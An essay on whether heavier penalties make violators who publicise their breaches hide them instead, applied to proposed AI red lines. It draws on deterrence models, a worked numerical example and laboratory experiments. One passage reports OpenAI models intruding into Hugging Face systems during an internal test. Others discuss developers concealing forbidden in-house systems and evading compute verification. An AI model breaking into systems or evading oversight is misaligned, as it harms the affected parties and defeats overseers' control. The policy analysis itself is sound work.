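# How harsher sanctions turn boastful violators into concealers

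## What a self-revealing breach is, and why the penalty matters

In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that he had made the world's first gene-edited babies, twin girls, and presented the work at a scientific summit in Hong Kong. In June 2019 the Russian molecular biologist Denis Rebrikov said he was considering doing the same, according to Scientific American's *Russian Biologist Plans More CRISPR-Edited Babies*. Both men went public voluntarily, without having been caught by an inspector.

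A *self-revealing breach* is a violation of a prohibition that the violator makes known, without any inspection or leak. Such breaches make enforcement easier, but one line of argument holds that enforcers can rely on them only while punishment is mild, because sensible violators who expect serious punishment will either keep quiet about the breach or not commit it. The question has become pressing for artificial intelligence because scientists and governments are debating outright bans on certain uses and behaviours of AI systems, and nobody yet has a good way to check who complies.

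A driver races through a city at night and posts the video. The speeding is the breach, and the video makes it self-revealing. A *sanction* is any harm that someone imposes on him for the breach, such as a fine or the loss of his licence. For companies and states, sanctions range from trade restrictions to armed attack. *Severity* is the size of the sanction, and *certainty* is the probability that he actually receives it. The *expected penalty* is severity multiplied by certainty. A €1,000 fine has an expected penalty of €100 if one speeder in ten receives it, the same as a €100 fine that every speeder receives. *Recognition* is what the driver gains when people know that he did it, such as followers or perhaps a sponsor.

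The expected loss from those two fines is equal only for a driver who keeps quiet. If he posts the video, he is almost certain to be fined. He can then expect to lose about €1,000 where fines are large and rare, but still only €100 where they are small and universal.

He Jiankui's case shows how much recognition a breach can bring. David Baltimore, who chaired the Hong Kong summit, recalls nearly 100 reporters and photographers in the auditorium, about 400 attendees and more than a million people watching online. A provincial inquiry later found that He had acted in pursuit of "personal fame and gain", according to Xinhua's *Guangdong releases preliminary investigation result of gene-edited babies* (2019). China's health ministry had banned the genetic modification of human embryos for reproduction in 2003, but the ban carried no penalties, according to Scientific American. Under that rule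 alone, the expected penalty was zero, however likely detection was.

### AI red lines and the trouble of checking them

A *red line* is a prohibition stated without exceptions. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a civil-society campaign that began at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, uses the term for specific prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. One of its examples is a ban on giving AI systems nuclear launch authority. The campaign does not endorse a particular list. It wants scientists and diplomats to settle the wording, and it asked governments to agree by the end of 2026.

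An earlier set comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings among AI scientists. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) prohibits five things: self-replication, power-seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and deception. The first prohibition rules out any system that can copy or upgrade itself without people's express approval and help.

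Little of this is law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that, among countries outside the leading group, those with prohibitions mostly restrict how people use general-purpose AI, whereas the international debate is largely about what the systems can do. The diplomatic outlook is also poor. President Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Two months later, five weeks before the campaign's deadline, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking states to develop a framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

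Who would have anything to announce depends partly on whether a red line covers uses or behaviours. A line on uses binds people, and the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* says authorities would enforce it in the usual way, with penalties after the fact. A line on behaviours binds the system itself, so the paper also proposes design requirements before release. Somebody who puts AI to a forbidden use has normally chosen to. A developer whose model copies itself may not have intended it and may not even notice. But some forbidden behaviours, such as a system improving itself or outdoing human experts at breaking into computers, could impress investors and customers, which would give its maker a reason to advertise them.

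That vanity would be useful to anyone designing a red line, because inspection is so hard. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the job into checking that a state or company's declared computing is what it claims to be and checking that it has no undeclared computing. They describe six methods, including security features inside AI chips, external devices that monitor the chips, and programmes for whistleblowers. Violators could probably get round the chip-based and device-based methods until research makes substantial progress. The methods that rely on staff are closer to ready, but their effectiveness is unclear. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) likewise judge that the vast majority of the approaches they review need years of research and development, though they think physical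 access to data centres could often substitute for the missing technology.

If violators announce their own breaches, a ban can work with little verification machinery. The authority needs the power to punish and someone to monitor public announcements. Neither published proposal relies on violators coming forward. IDAIS asks governments to require registration of large training runs and developers to demonstrate that their systems will not cross the red lines. The Global Call proposes an international verification body alongside "severe penalties". But a legislature can enact a severe penalty well before engineers have built the tools to verify compliance, and in the meantime a regulator would depend heavily on what developers choose to tell it.

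### The argument

The case against counting on self-revelation runs as follows.

1. Announcing a breach brings the violator recognition.
2. Announcing also makes punishment nearly certain.
3. Hiding the breach lowers the chance of punishment, at some cost.
4. As the sanction grows, the second effect comes to outweigh the first.
5. So a regime that relied on announcements loses its source of information as it gains force.

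The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which simple arithmetic makes plausible. Suppose a company that hides a breach still runs a one-in-ten risk of punishment. Raising the fine by €1 million adds nearly €1 million to what it can expect to pay if it announces the breach, but only €100,000 if it hides it. The recognition it gains by announcing stays the same. If the fine keeps rising, at some point the extra expected fine from announcing outweighs the value of that recognition. Whether the company stops announcing breaches before it stops committing them depends on quantities specified in formal models of deterrence.

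Scher and Thiergart expect something similar for AI. They write that without restrictions, large training runs (the long computations that produce new models) will probably take place in a few large data centres. Under an international ban, anyone trying to evade it will probably do so covertly, for instance by spreading one run over many smaller sites of around 5,000 chips each. This is a forecast about well-resourced states, and no such ban has yet tested it.

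Each premise can fail. Premise 1 needs an audience that admires the act, or at least pays for it. If everybody finds the act repellent, the violator may gain nothing by revealing it. The Hong Kong organisers let He Jiankui speak and then called the procedure irresponsible in the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018). Premise 2 assumes an authority with the reach and the will to punish. Premise 4 assumes that recognition does not rise with the sanction, which is false of some dissidents and outlaws. A long prison sentence can make them famous, and a government that lengthens it may provoke more public defiance.

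Premise 3 looks like the one to examine most closely for AI. Selling a forbidden product to millions of customers is nearly impossible to hide, but a company could more easily hide a forbidden system that it builds and uses in-house. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) describes AI systems that are considerably more capable than anything public and remain inside company laboratories, and describes this as increasingly common. A company with such a system could conceal a breach simply by continuing not to publish. Hiding would then take little effort, so a fairly modest sanction might be enough to dissuade the company from announcing the breach.

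### Four ways to respond to a heavier sanction

The common claim that harsh penalties drive violators underground merges four responses that have very different consequences.

The would-be violator may refrain, which is the purpose of the ban and what many people expect of tougher rules. An article in Scientific American on embryo editing, for example, allows that stricter enforcement could deter future mavericks. Or the violator may go ahead and hide the violation, as the argument above predicts for some range of sanctions.

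He may also move to another jurisdiction, where the act is legal or goes unpunished. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines give this as a reason for wanting a treaty, since companies could otherwise evade the rules by relocating. A violator who moves has little need to hide what he did. He can announce it from there, and the authority back home may know exactly what happened but be unable to punish him.

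Finally, he may redefine the act so that it no longer counts. Under the IDAIS line against systems that improve themselves without human approval, a company could have an engineer approve each batch of changes without reading them, then proudly publish the results. The room for this depends on the wording of the prohibition. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, contrasts self-replication, which involves identifiable actions, with "power-seeking", where it is difficult to tell a system that gathers resources for a harmless task from one that is accumulating influence. A heavy sanction on a vague prohibition may produce more lawyering than secrecy. Rebrikov's plan was similar but more respectable. He meant to seek approval from three government agencies first, to reduce the chance of punishment.

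Only hiding deprives the authority of information about breaches that still occur. Violators who relocate or redefine their activity defeat the ban openly. Wider treaties and tighter definitions can address those responses, but they would do nothing about a violator who conceals. Evidence that a tough law failed is therefore not enough to show that it led anyone to hide.

### Boasts, declarations and confessions

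What a violator announces matters as much as whether he announces anything. A violator who boasts is seeking recognition for a breach he has already completed. *Making sense of it all*, an ethical analysis of the He Jiankui case, recounts that he announced the twins on YouTube on 25 November 2018. He Jiankui had not been open until then. The provincial inquiry found that he had intentionally dodged supervision, and the summit's organisers complained of a lack of transparency in how he developed, reviewed and carried out the procedure. So even under a ban without penalties, the authorities heard about the breach only after the children were born. For embryo editing, learning of a breach late still helps to prevent another. It would be much less useful for a red line meant to prevent an irreversible loss of control over AI.

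A declaration of intent is more useful than a boast because it comes before the act. Rebrikov had implanted nothing when he spoke to *Nature*, so regulators still had time to object and other scientists had time to argue with him. Declaring an intention often breaks no rule, and it lets the speaker test how the authorities will react. But it also leads them to watch him before he has gained much. A severe sanction for the act could well silence declarations along with boasts, and regulators would then lose the warnings that come early enough to prevent a breach.

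Confessing an accident brings little glory, so those responsible usually do it because somebody else may reveal it first or because candour may earn lenience. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that its own models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. Hugging Face had published a notice of the intrusion five days before, without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, so OpenAI's disclosure added the culprit's identity. A heavier sanction discourages such confessions mainly when outsiders are unlikely to find the culprit anyway, because otherwise staying silent does little to avoid the penalty.

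### Silence has two readings

This makes the argument hard to test. Suppose violators announce eight breaches in one year, a heavy sanction takes effect, and they announce one the year after. There may have been ten breaches in the first year and one in the second, in which case the sanction worked very well. Or there may have been ten in both years, and nine violators kept quiet in the second. The number of announcements is the number of breaches times the share that violators announce, so we cannot tell from the count alone which of the two fell.

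Announcements can also become rarer for reasons unrelated to punishment. Much of the recognition goes to whoever is first, so a second or third violator has less to boast about. AI companies also have their own motives for secrecy. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions that a company may fear its government will nationalise it if its progress becomes known.

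Telling the two readings apart takes evidence that does not depend on the violator's willingness to speak, such as inspections, laboratory tests, leaks, reports from victims, or experiments in which the researcher sees every choice. In the speech that Xinhua reported, Guterres asked for greater transparency about serious incidents and near misses so that countries could learn from one another. If the argument is right, severe penalties for those incidents could reduce that transparency. A government that judged its penalties by the number of breaches violators announce would count a drop as a success under either reading.

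## What theory predicts about announcing, hiding and refraining

A drop in announcements can mean that violators are committing fewer breaches or hiding more of them, depending on how much they stand to gain from announcing, hiding or refraining. Economists have modelled law-breaking as this kind of choice since the 1960s, though for a long time almost all of them left out the option of hiding.

In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974, first published in 1968) assumed that a person breaks the law when he expects to gain more from it than from any other use of his time. The state controls two things that affect this decision, the probability of conviction and the punishment. Becker asked which combination minimises society's total loss, including the net harm from offences, spending on police and courts, and the cost of punishments. Catching people takes labour and equipment, but a fine costs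 society almost nothing because it only moves money from the offender to everybody else. Since a large, rare fine can carry the same expected penalty as a small, common one, the state can raise the fine, catch fewer people and save most of its enforcement spending. Becker concluded that if offenders care only about the average outcome, the state does best with a very high fine and a probability of conviction close to zero.

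He doubted that real offenders were like that. Statistical work on seven American felonies suggested that offenders responded more to the probability of conviction than to the punishment, which in his framework means they enjoy risk. Against such people, the best policy combines a moderate probability of conviction with moderate punishment. He also noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very severe.

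Two centuries earlier, the Italian reformer Cesare Beccaria had preferred the opposite mix. He argued in *Of Crimes and Punishments* that a small but certain punishment makes a stronger impression than a severe one that people hope to escape, and that very severe punishments lead men to commit further crimes to avoid the penalty for the first. A robber who faces the gallows, for example, has a reason to kill the witness. Becker's basic model leaves out this motive because the state sets the probability of conviction, and nothing the robber does after the robbery can change it.

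### Offenders who pay to stay hidden

*Detection avoidance* is effort or money that a violator spends to lower the chance of being caught. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, added it to Becker's model and found that the best fine is not necessarily the highest possible. Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, calculates that if the fine is $100,000, an offender gains $1,000 on average from cutting his chance of detection by one percentage point. Doubling the fine doubles that gain. One of Malik's examples is the radar detector, which a speeding driver might think worth buying only after the fine rises. Raising a fine therefore has a drawback that Becker had not counted, since some offenders respond by spending more on concealment, which is of no use to anyone else.

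Sanchirico, a law professor, complained that enforcement theory described how enforcers catch violators but neglected how violators evade them. He stated Malik's point as a general principle, that punishing an act discourages it but also encourages those who still commit it to work harder at hiding it. The same principle limits the obvious remedy, which is to punish the hiding as well. American legislators did this when they toughened the law on obstruction of justice after the corporate scandals of the early 2000s. People who still shred documents under threat of prison will also shred the records of the shredding. Sanchirico mentions the rapper Lil' Kim, who lied to a grand jury and then lied about it at her perjury trial.

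He argues that punishment alone could remove the incentive for cover-ups only if the law penalised each layer of concealment more heavily than the layer it hides. No court could do this, because nobody can reliably tell a cover-up of a cover-up from an ordinary one. He thinks penalties for obstruction still deter some people from committing the original offence, because they make it less attractive to anyone who would need to conceal it. But he considers them a poor way to reduce concealment, and would prefer that investigators make concealment less effective.

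Some forms of hiding cannot be punished. Nussim and Tabbach (2008) give two examples in *(Non)Regulable Avoidance and the Perils of Punishment*: never creating the incriminating evidence, and fighting the charge zealously in court. Punishing shredding may reduce neither total avoidance nor crime, because offenders can switch to writing nothing down. This is a worry for AI red lines too. A developer that never tests whether its model can copy itself has no results to conceal, so a rule against destroying results would not affect it.

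Making hiding more expensive beforehand might work better. In *Controlling Avoidance*, Tabbach and Nussim find that such measures reduce both avoidance and crime, whereas penalties imposed afterwards may increase both. They suggest making lawyers and accountants liable for helping with a cover-up, which would make their help harder to buy or more expensive.

Tabbach (2010), in *The Social Desirability of Punishment Avoidance*, argues that what offenders spend on hiding is not pure waste, because it can replace some punishment that costs society more, such as prison. This is reasonable if the state's only aim is to deter crime, but less persuasive when the state also needs to find out what happened, for example if somebody has built a dangerous system that is still running.

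### When more severity deters less

In the theory described so far, a heavier sanction deters some violators but makes others hide. In several models, it can also increase the number or gravity of offences.

Langlais (2006), in *Detection avoidance and deterrence*, partly supports Becker's case for the maximum fine. In Langlais's model, hiding helps an offender more when the authorities search harder, much as a radar detector is useful only on roads with radar. Dechenaux and Samuel (2016), in *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections*, explain that if the state raises the fine and searches less, the higher fine gives offenders more reason to hide, but the reduced search gives them less. If the reduced search has the stronger effect, the maximum fine is best. But Langlais also found that under these conditions a more repressive policy leads to fewer arrests while offenders may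 commit more crimes, so arrest figures can mislead in the same way as counts of announcements.

The best fine can also depend on whether inspectors give notice. In Dechenaux and Samuel's model, the maximum fine is always best under surprise inspections, even though firms can spend money on hiding. A lower fine may be better if inspections are announced.

Nussim and Tabbach (2009), in *Deterrence and avoidance*, show more generally that raising punishment, or spending more on enforcement, can increase crime when offenders are able to hide. For example, an offender facing a heavier fine may pay for better concealment, which lowers his risk on each further offence and may lead him to commit more of them. Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) find a similar effect in a model of price-fixing. A higher fine can lead a cartel to hide better and then overcharge its customers by more, but only where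 the authority also runs a leniency programme for members who confess.

These results show that harsher sanctions can backfire under stated conditions, but how often those conditions hold is an empirical question. They also leave out anything the offender might gain from being known.

### A worked example with recognition

The following model uses invented numbers to illustrate the conditions under which the argument about boastful violators holds. A company is considering a forbidden act. All amounts are in millions of euros.

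- *b* is what the act is worth to the company even if nobody ever hears of it.
- *r* is the recognition it gains if people know.
- *c* is the cost of hiding.
- *a* is the probability that the authority punishes an announced breach, and *q* the probability that it punishes a hidden one.
- *S* is the sanction.

The company can do one of three things, and on average they leave it with:

- announce: *b* + *r* − *aS*
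- hide: *b* − *c* − *qS*
- refrain: 0

Let *b* = 4, *r* = 6, *c* = 1, *a* = 1 and *q* = 0.2. Announcing then yields 10 − *S* and hiding yields 3 − 0.2*S*. With no sanction, the company announces, since 10 is more than 3. As the sanction rises, announcing loses value five times as fast as hiding, and both yield 1.25 when *S* is 8.75. The company hides when *S* is between 8.75 and 15, and refrains above 15 because hiding then yields less than zero.

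Sanctions between 8.75 and 15 form a *concealment range*, in which the company still commits the breach but no longer announces it. Suppose that a hundred identical companies face a sanction of 8, and the legislature raises it to 10. At 8, the authority hears of all hundred breaches. At 10, the companies still commit all hundred, but the authority discovers only about twenty. Fines fall from 8 to an average of 2 per company. Each company is nonetheless worse off than before, because it loses the recognition it gained by announcing the breach and pays to hide it.

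Not every violator has such a range. To find out who does, take the sanction at which announcing stops being worthwhile, which is *S* = (*b* + *r*)/*a*. If hiding still yields something at that point, the violator will hide before he refrains. This requires

*b* − *c* − *q*(*b* + *r*)/*a* > 0,

which rearranges to

*q*/*a* < (*b* − *c*)/(*b* + *r*).

The left side is the risk of punishment for a hidden breach relative to an announced one. The right side is the fraction of the act's public value that remains if the violator keeps it secret. In the example the left side is 0.2 and the right side is 0.3, so the range exists. Because the sanction *S* does not appear in the condition, a legislature that changes only the severity can move a violator into his concealment range or past its upper end, but cannot remove the range.

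Changing one number at a time shows which violators the argument fits.

| What changes | Announces if *S* is | Hides if *S* is | Refrains if *S* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | below 8.75 | 8.75 to 15 | above 15 |
| The act is worth little in itself (*b* = 1.5) | below 7.5 | never | above 7.5 |
| Hidden breaches are easier to find (*q* = 0.4) | below 10 | never | above 10 |
| Recognition doubles (*r* = 12) | below 16 | never | above 16 |
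| Hiding costs nothing (*c* = 0) | below 7.5 | 7.5 to 20 | above 20 |

A violator with *b* = 1.5 is mainly after fame. A secret breach would bring him half a million after the cost of hiding, and even a modest risk of punishment wipes out that gain. He announces his breaches until the penalty makes that no longer worthwhile, then stops committing them. Tough penalties therefore deter him, as is usually hoped, and his silence means that he has given up.

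Better detection has the same effect on a company that would profit in secret. With *q* = 0.4, hiding stops being worthwhile at a sanction of 7.5, at which the company would still announce, so it never conceals. A company with a forbidden in-house AI system can hide it almost for free (*c* is close to zero), so it conceals over a wider range of sanctions, which begins lower and ends much higher.

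The argument holds for violations that are hard to detect and benefit the violator even without publicity. It fails for stunts, which depend on publicity, and for breaches that inspectors would probably find anyway.

Real populations contain both sorts of violator. In a group of a hundred companies, fifty with *b* = 4 and fifty with *b* = 1.5, all announce their breaches when the sanction is 7. When it rises to 10, the fifty fame-seekers refrain and the other fifty hide, and the authority finds about ten of them. Breaches have halved, but a minister counting only detected breaches could say that they had fallen by 90 per cent, and a critic could say that the law had only driven them underground. Langlais (2007), in *Too much or not enough crimes?*, models a similar sorting, in which the penal law separates people who refrain, people who offend without precautions and people who offend and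 dissemble. His dissemblers, however, are protecting their gains in case of arrest, and recognition plays no part.

### Becker's bargain, and other things an authority might try

Becker's advice to replace inspectors with higher fines has a drawback when violators can announce their breaches, because it can lead them to hide instead. Suppose one policy sets a sanction of 5 with *q* = 0.4 and another sets a sanction of 20 with *q* = 0.1. Under either policy, a company that hides a breach expects to lose 2 to sanctions and keep a profit of 1. Announcing the breach yields 5 under the first policy but a loss of 10 under the second. The company therefore commits the breach under both policies but announces it only under the first. Moving to the second policy leaves deterrence unchanged, and the authority loses information it had been getting without inspections.

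The authority cannot always raise the sanction past 15. In the standard theory surveyed in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005), a fine cannot exceed what the offender owns. If the company in the example is worth 12, the largest possible fine will stop it from announcing the violation but not from committing it. The authority would need some other sanction, such as prison for the managers.

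The upper limit may also move. The example offers only one way of hiding, at a fixed price, whereas Malik's offenders choose how much concealment to buy. Suppose that the company can pay 2 instead of 1 and so reduce *q* from 0.2 to 0.1. The better concealment is worth the extra money only when the sanction exceeds 10, and the company then refrains only when the sanction exceeds 20. The legislature therefore needs a higher sanction to stop the act, and at sanctions between 10 and 20 the authority discovers one breach in ten instead of one in five.

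If the company also faces a separate penalty of 5 for having concealed the breach, its choice depends on which kinds of concealment are available. With only the cheap concealment, the company never conceals. It announces up to a sanction of 10 and refrains above it. If the better concealment is available too, the company uses it when the sanction is between about 9.4 and 15, a narrower range than the 8.75 to 20 over which it conceals without the penalty. Sanchirico's pessimism about punishing cover-ups is half right here, because the penalty deters some breaches but makes those still concealed harder to find.

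Another approach is to make refraining more attractive. Nussim and Tabbach find that better legal alternatives reduce both crime and avoidance, and the same happens in the example. If the company has a lawful project worth 1.25 that it can pursue only if it refrains, it still announces up to a sanction of 8.75, but above that it switches straight to the lawful project. There is no longer a range of sanctions in which it hides, although the sanction and the inspections haven't changed. For a researcher who wants to be first at something, a permitted route to the same renown might have this effect.

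Unlike in the previous models, a heavier sanction here never leads the company to commit a breach it would otherwise have avoided, because the sanction lowers the value of announcing and of hiding but doesn't change the value of refraining. This result assumes that the breach is a single act that the company either commits or doesn't. If violators also choose the size of the breach, as cartels choose how much to overcharge in Jensen and colleagues' model, a tougher law could lead to worse breaches as well as more concealment.

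### What the example takes for granted

Outside a laboratory, the violator has to guess *q*. If he believes that the authority punishes one hidden breach in ten when it actually punishes one in five, he will keep hiding until the sanction reaches 30 instead of 15. Overconfidence therefore widens the range of sanctions at which he conceals. These mistakes also matter more as sanctions get heavier, because misjudging *q* by 0.1 shifts his estimate of the expected sanction by 1 when the sanction is 10 and by 3 when it is 30.

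The example also assumes that the company treats a one-in-five chance of losing 10 the same as a certain loss of 2. A violator who enjoys risk will find hiding more attractive, so he will stop announcing at a lower sanction and refrain only at a higher one. A cautious violator will hide over a narrower range of sanctions. Becker's evidence pointed to a taste for risk, but it came from robbers, burglars and other felons, and there is little reason to think company boards share that taste.

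A more serious difficulty is that people within a company have different interests. The firm may pay the fine while a particular scientist gets much of the recognition, so doubling the fine barely changes his own calculation. He may want to publish when his employer wants silence. Hiding a violation also takes many people, who are not always willing or competent. Sanchirico reports that in 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen dismissed some of its shredding staff to save money. By June 2001, its accountants on the Enron account were surrounded by paper that, under the firm's own policy, should have been destroyed long before. Sanchirico also describes the kind of manager who tells her subordinates to shred documents but keeps some for herself in case she needs something to trade with prosecutors.

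Leaks of this sort can eliminate the concealment range even without inspectors. Suppose that each colleague who knows about the breach has a 5 per cent chance of exposing it, independently of the others, and that the authority always punishes an exposed breach. With seven colleagues, the chance that at least one talks is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30 per cent, which is just enough to eliminate the range in the example. With three, the chance is about 14 per cent and the range remains. Concealment is therefore a greater concern when only a handful of people need to know about the breach, and a company that expects severe punishment has a reason to tell fewer people. Colleagues' decisions to talk may also be less independent than assumed here, since people who share a project often share a view of whether it was wrong.

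The calculations so far also leave out conscience. Many people would never commit the act, even without a sanction. Others might commit it but dislike lying about it, which adds to the cost of hiding, *c*. Even a small addition can be enough to prevent concealment. If *c* rises from 1 to 2, the company announces the act up to a sanction of 10 and refrains above that. In this respect, someone who believes in the act but dislikes lying is easier to regulate than someone who lies readily.

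The last assumption is that the authority can raise *S* without changing *a* or *q*. Becker's reluctant juries are one reason to doubt this, and Beccaria also expected cruel laws to lead to impunity. If juries convict half as often when the punishment becomes very harsh, both probabilities halve, and in the example the company announces up to 17.5 and hides from there to 30. The ratio *q*/*a* is the same, so there is still a concealment range at higher sanctions.

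The opposite can also happen, because an offence that the public takes more seriously may attract more investigators as well as a longer sentence. Becker found that the more serious of the seven American felonies carried both a higher probability of conviction and more time in prison. If the sanction in the example rises from 8 to 12 and *q* rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the company goes directly from announcing its breach to not committing it. If the sanction rises to 12 but *q* stays at 0.2, the company hides the breach. An AI red line with a severe penalty and no working means of inspection would put developers in this second situation.

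## Studies in which the penalty was changed

In a laboratory, the researcher can see even the breaches that participants hide from whoever plays the authority, so she can tell concealment from restraint. Participants in the main experiments could not win fame by announcing what they had done. But the experiments do test whether people try harder to hide a breach when they have more to lose, and whether they are less willing to come forward when doing so carries a heavier penalty.

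### A tax contest in Innsbruck

*The excess burden of tax evasion* (Bayer and Sutter, 2004) reports the most direct test of hiding. The study paired 240 students at the University of Innsbruck, one as taxpayer and one as tax authority, and each pair played 20 rounds for money. In each round, the taxpayer had an 80 per cent chance of earning 1,000 Taler, the game's currency, and otherwise earned nothing. The taxpayer then declared an income of 1,000 or zero, and could buy up to ten units of concealment at 20 Taler each. The authority saw only the declaration, and could buy up to ten units of detection at 40 Taler each.

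The probability that the authority could prove evasion was its units of detection divided by the total units both sides bought. If each side bought five, the probability was 50 per cent, and it fell to 33 per cent if the taxpayer then doubled his concealment to ten. If an evader bought no concealment, the authority could always prove the evasion.

Bayer and Sutter set the tax rate at either 25 or 40 per cent, and made a convicted evader pay either 1.25 times or twice the tax he had evaded. Each pair played under only one of the four combinations, with 30 pairs in each. In their model, a taxpayer who cares only about his average earnings evades every time, and both sides spend on hiding or searching roughly in proportion to what a convicted evader has to pay. A heavier fine should therefore produce more hiding and more searching, which largely cancel out, so the predicted detection rate is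 between 25 and 29 per cent in all four versions.

| | Tax 25%, pays 1.25 times | Tax 25%, pays double | Tax 40%, pays 1.25 times | Tax 40%, pays double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment on conviction (Taler) | 312.5 | 500 | 500 | 800 |
| Units of concealment predicted | 3 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Units that evaders bought | 6.9 | 7.2 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Taxpayers with income who evaded | 54% | 49% | 68% | 63% |
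| Evasions that the authority proved | 31% | 36% | 39% | 32% |
| Taxpayers' average earnings compared with full honesty (Taler) | +159 | −595 | +496 | −119 |

Higher taxes significantly increased both evasion and concealment, but heavier fines had no significant effect on either. Under the heavier fine, evasion was five percentage points lower at both tax rates, and evaders bought about a third of a unit more concealment at the lower tax rate and almost no more at the higher one.

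This counts against the argument, which depends on violators responding to the size of the sanction, and almost as much against the ordinary theory of deterrence. A taxpayer who always declared honestly would have earned 12,000 Taler on average at the lower tax rate and 9,600 at the higher one. Under the lighter fine, the taxpayers earned slightly more than this. Under the heavier fine they earned less, so cheating was losing them money, but they went on cheating nearly as often.

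Taxpayers seem to have cared more about what they could keep than about what they could lose. In two of the versions, conviction cost the same 500 Taler, but successful evasion saved 250 Taler at the lower tax rate and 400 at the higher one. Evaders bought the maximum ten units of concealment 24 per cent of the time at the lower rate and 52 per cent at the higher one, although the model predicts equal concealment. Bayer and Sutter suggest that taxpayers regarded their gross income as already theirs, and so experienced the tax itself as a loss.

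There are reasons to be cautious about the result for fines. Under the lightest penalty, the students already bought almost seven units of concealment when the optimum in the model was three, so they had less room to increase it. They also learned slowly, because after each round they found out only whether the authority had proved evasion. In the first five rounds, evasion was almost identical in all four versions. Thirty pairs per version may also be too few to detect a modest effect, which is a particular concern because evasion was lower under the heavier fine at both tax rates. However, the results were much the same in extra sessions where each side could see the other's past choices.

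Conviction had a clearer effect than the size of the fine. The authorities proved 390 of the 1,121 evasions. After a conviction, taxpayers declared honestly about as often as usual, but those who evaded again bought more concealment in roughly 70 per cent of cases. Some of this increase would have happened anyway, since an authority was more likely to win in a round when the taxpayer had bought little concealment. The authorities mostly searched less after a conviction, apparently expecting the taxpayer to have learned his lesson. The taxpayers' response supports a narrower version of the argument, in which violators learn to hide once they have been punished and the size of the nominal penalty matters much less.

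Hiding and searching used up between 13 and 20 per cent of all income, and in every version the authorities spent more on detection than they recovered in back taxes and fines. Heavier fines did not significantly increase this waste, although Malik's theory gives a reason to expect that they would.

### Paying for cover

Students at Konstanz in 2010 and Potsdam in 2024 played a simpler game. In the Konstanz version, a participant could take 5 points from somebody else, at a 25 per cent risk of a 10-point fine. He could pay up to 2 points beforehand to reduce that risk, to as little as 5 per cent. Each tenth of a point he paid lowered the risk by one percentage point and his expected fine by a tenth of a point, so a thief who cared only about his average earnings would do equally well whether or not he paid.

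The Konstanz thieves nevertheless spent between 1.3 and 1.7 points on average, and their most common choice was the maximum. In Potsdam, thieves spent a little over half of the maximum. People evidently like to spend on concealment even when it is unprofitable, perhaps because they dislike risk or simply dislike being found out.

The fine was the same size throughout, so the game cannot show whether a harsher fine increases hiding. The experimenters varied whether the victim or the enforcer received the money. In Konstanz, thieves paid more for cover when the fine went to the victim and detection was purely random than when the enforcer kept the fine and influenced detection. There was no significant difference in the larger Potsdam experiment, which varied only who received the money.

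Participants in Potsdam also rated how socially acceptable each choice was, and they judged paying for maximum cover almost as harshly as the theft. Yet most of those who stole paid for some cover. In theory, a distaste for concealment can keep violators open about what they have done, but here it was usually too weak to stop people from hiding once they had decided to steal.

A penalty can increase violations even when violators cannot hide. *Do negative incentives encourage stealing?* (Hörisch and Strassmair, 2007) describes a preliminary version of another experiment, with 258 students from Mannheim and Heidelberg. Half of them could take money from a partner under various combinations of fine and detection probability. On average they took more under small penalties than under none, and only very large penalties reduced theft substantially. With no penalty, about half took everything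 or nearly everything, while the others showed some restraint. Hörisch and Strassmair attribute the increase under small penalties to a weakening of the sense of fairness behind that restraint. A rise in violations after a government introduces a modest fine is therefore not good evidence that violators have learned to hide.

### Cartels that can turn themselves in

In price-fixing experiments, unlike in the tax contest, participants can report their own breach. *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2008) describes one such experiment with 390 students in Stockholm and Rome. Pairs of students played rival firms that set prices over many rounds. Theory predicted that competing firms would charge 3 and earn 100 points each per round, but if both charged 9, each earned 180. The students could discuss prices before setting them, which counted as forming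 a cartel.

In one version, cartels carried no penalty. In the others, the authority had a 10 per cent chance of detecting a cartel in each round, and each member of a detected cartel paid 200 points. Members could also report the cartel. In the version with only a fine, a member who reported still paid in full. Two versions offered a *self-reporting discount*, a lower sanction for a violator who reports the breach before the authority finds it. With leniency, a member who reported alone paid nothing, while the partner paid the full fine. With a reward, that member also received the partner's fine. If both reported at once, each paid half the fine.

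| | No law | Plain fine | Leniency | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a cartel in a given round | 96% | 58% | 26% | 23% |
| Cartels that a member reported in a given round | not possible | 9% | 51% | 94% |
| Average price within cartels | 5.0 | 6.1 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| Average price overall | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.0 |

The fine was always 200 points, so the differences between the last three columns come from what a member paid or earned by confessing. Among students who secretly undercut the agreed price, 0.2 per cent also reported the cartel under the plain fine, compared with 70 per cent with leniency and 90 per cent with the reward. Confessions can therefore be common under a sanction, as long as those who confess do not have to pay it.

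Multiplying the first two rows gives a rough count of the reports the authority would have received. Out of a hundred pairs, members reported about five cartels per round under the plain fine and thirteen with leniency, even though leniency had more than halved the number of cartels. An authority that judged its policy by the number of reports would have thought price-fixing was spreading.

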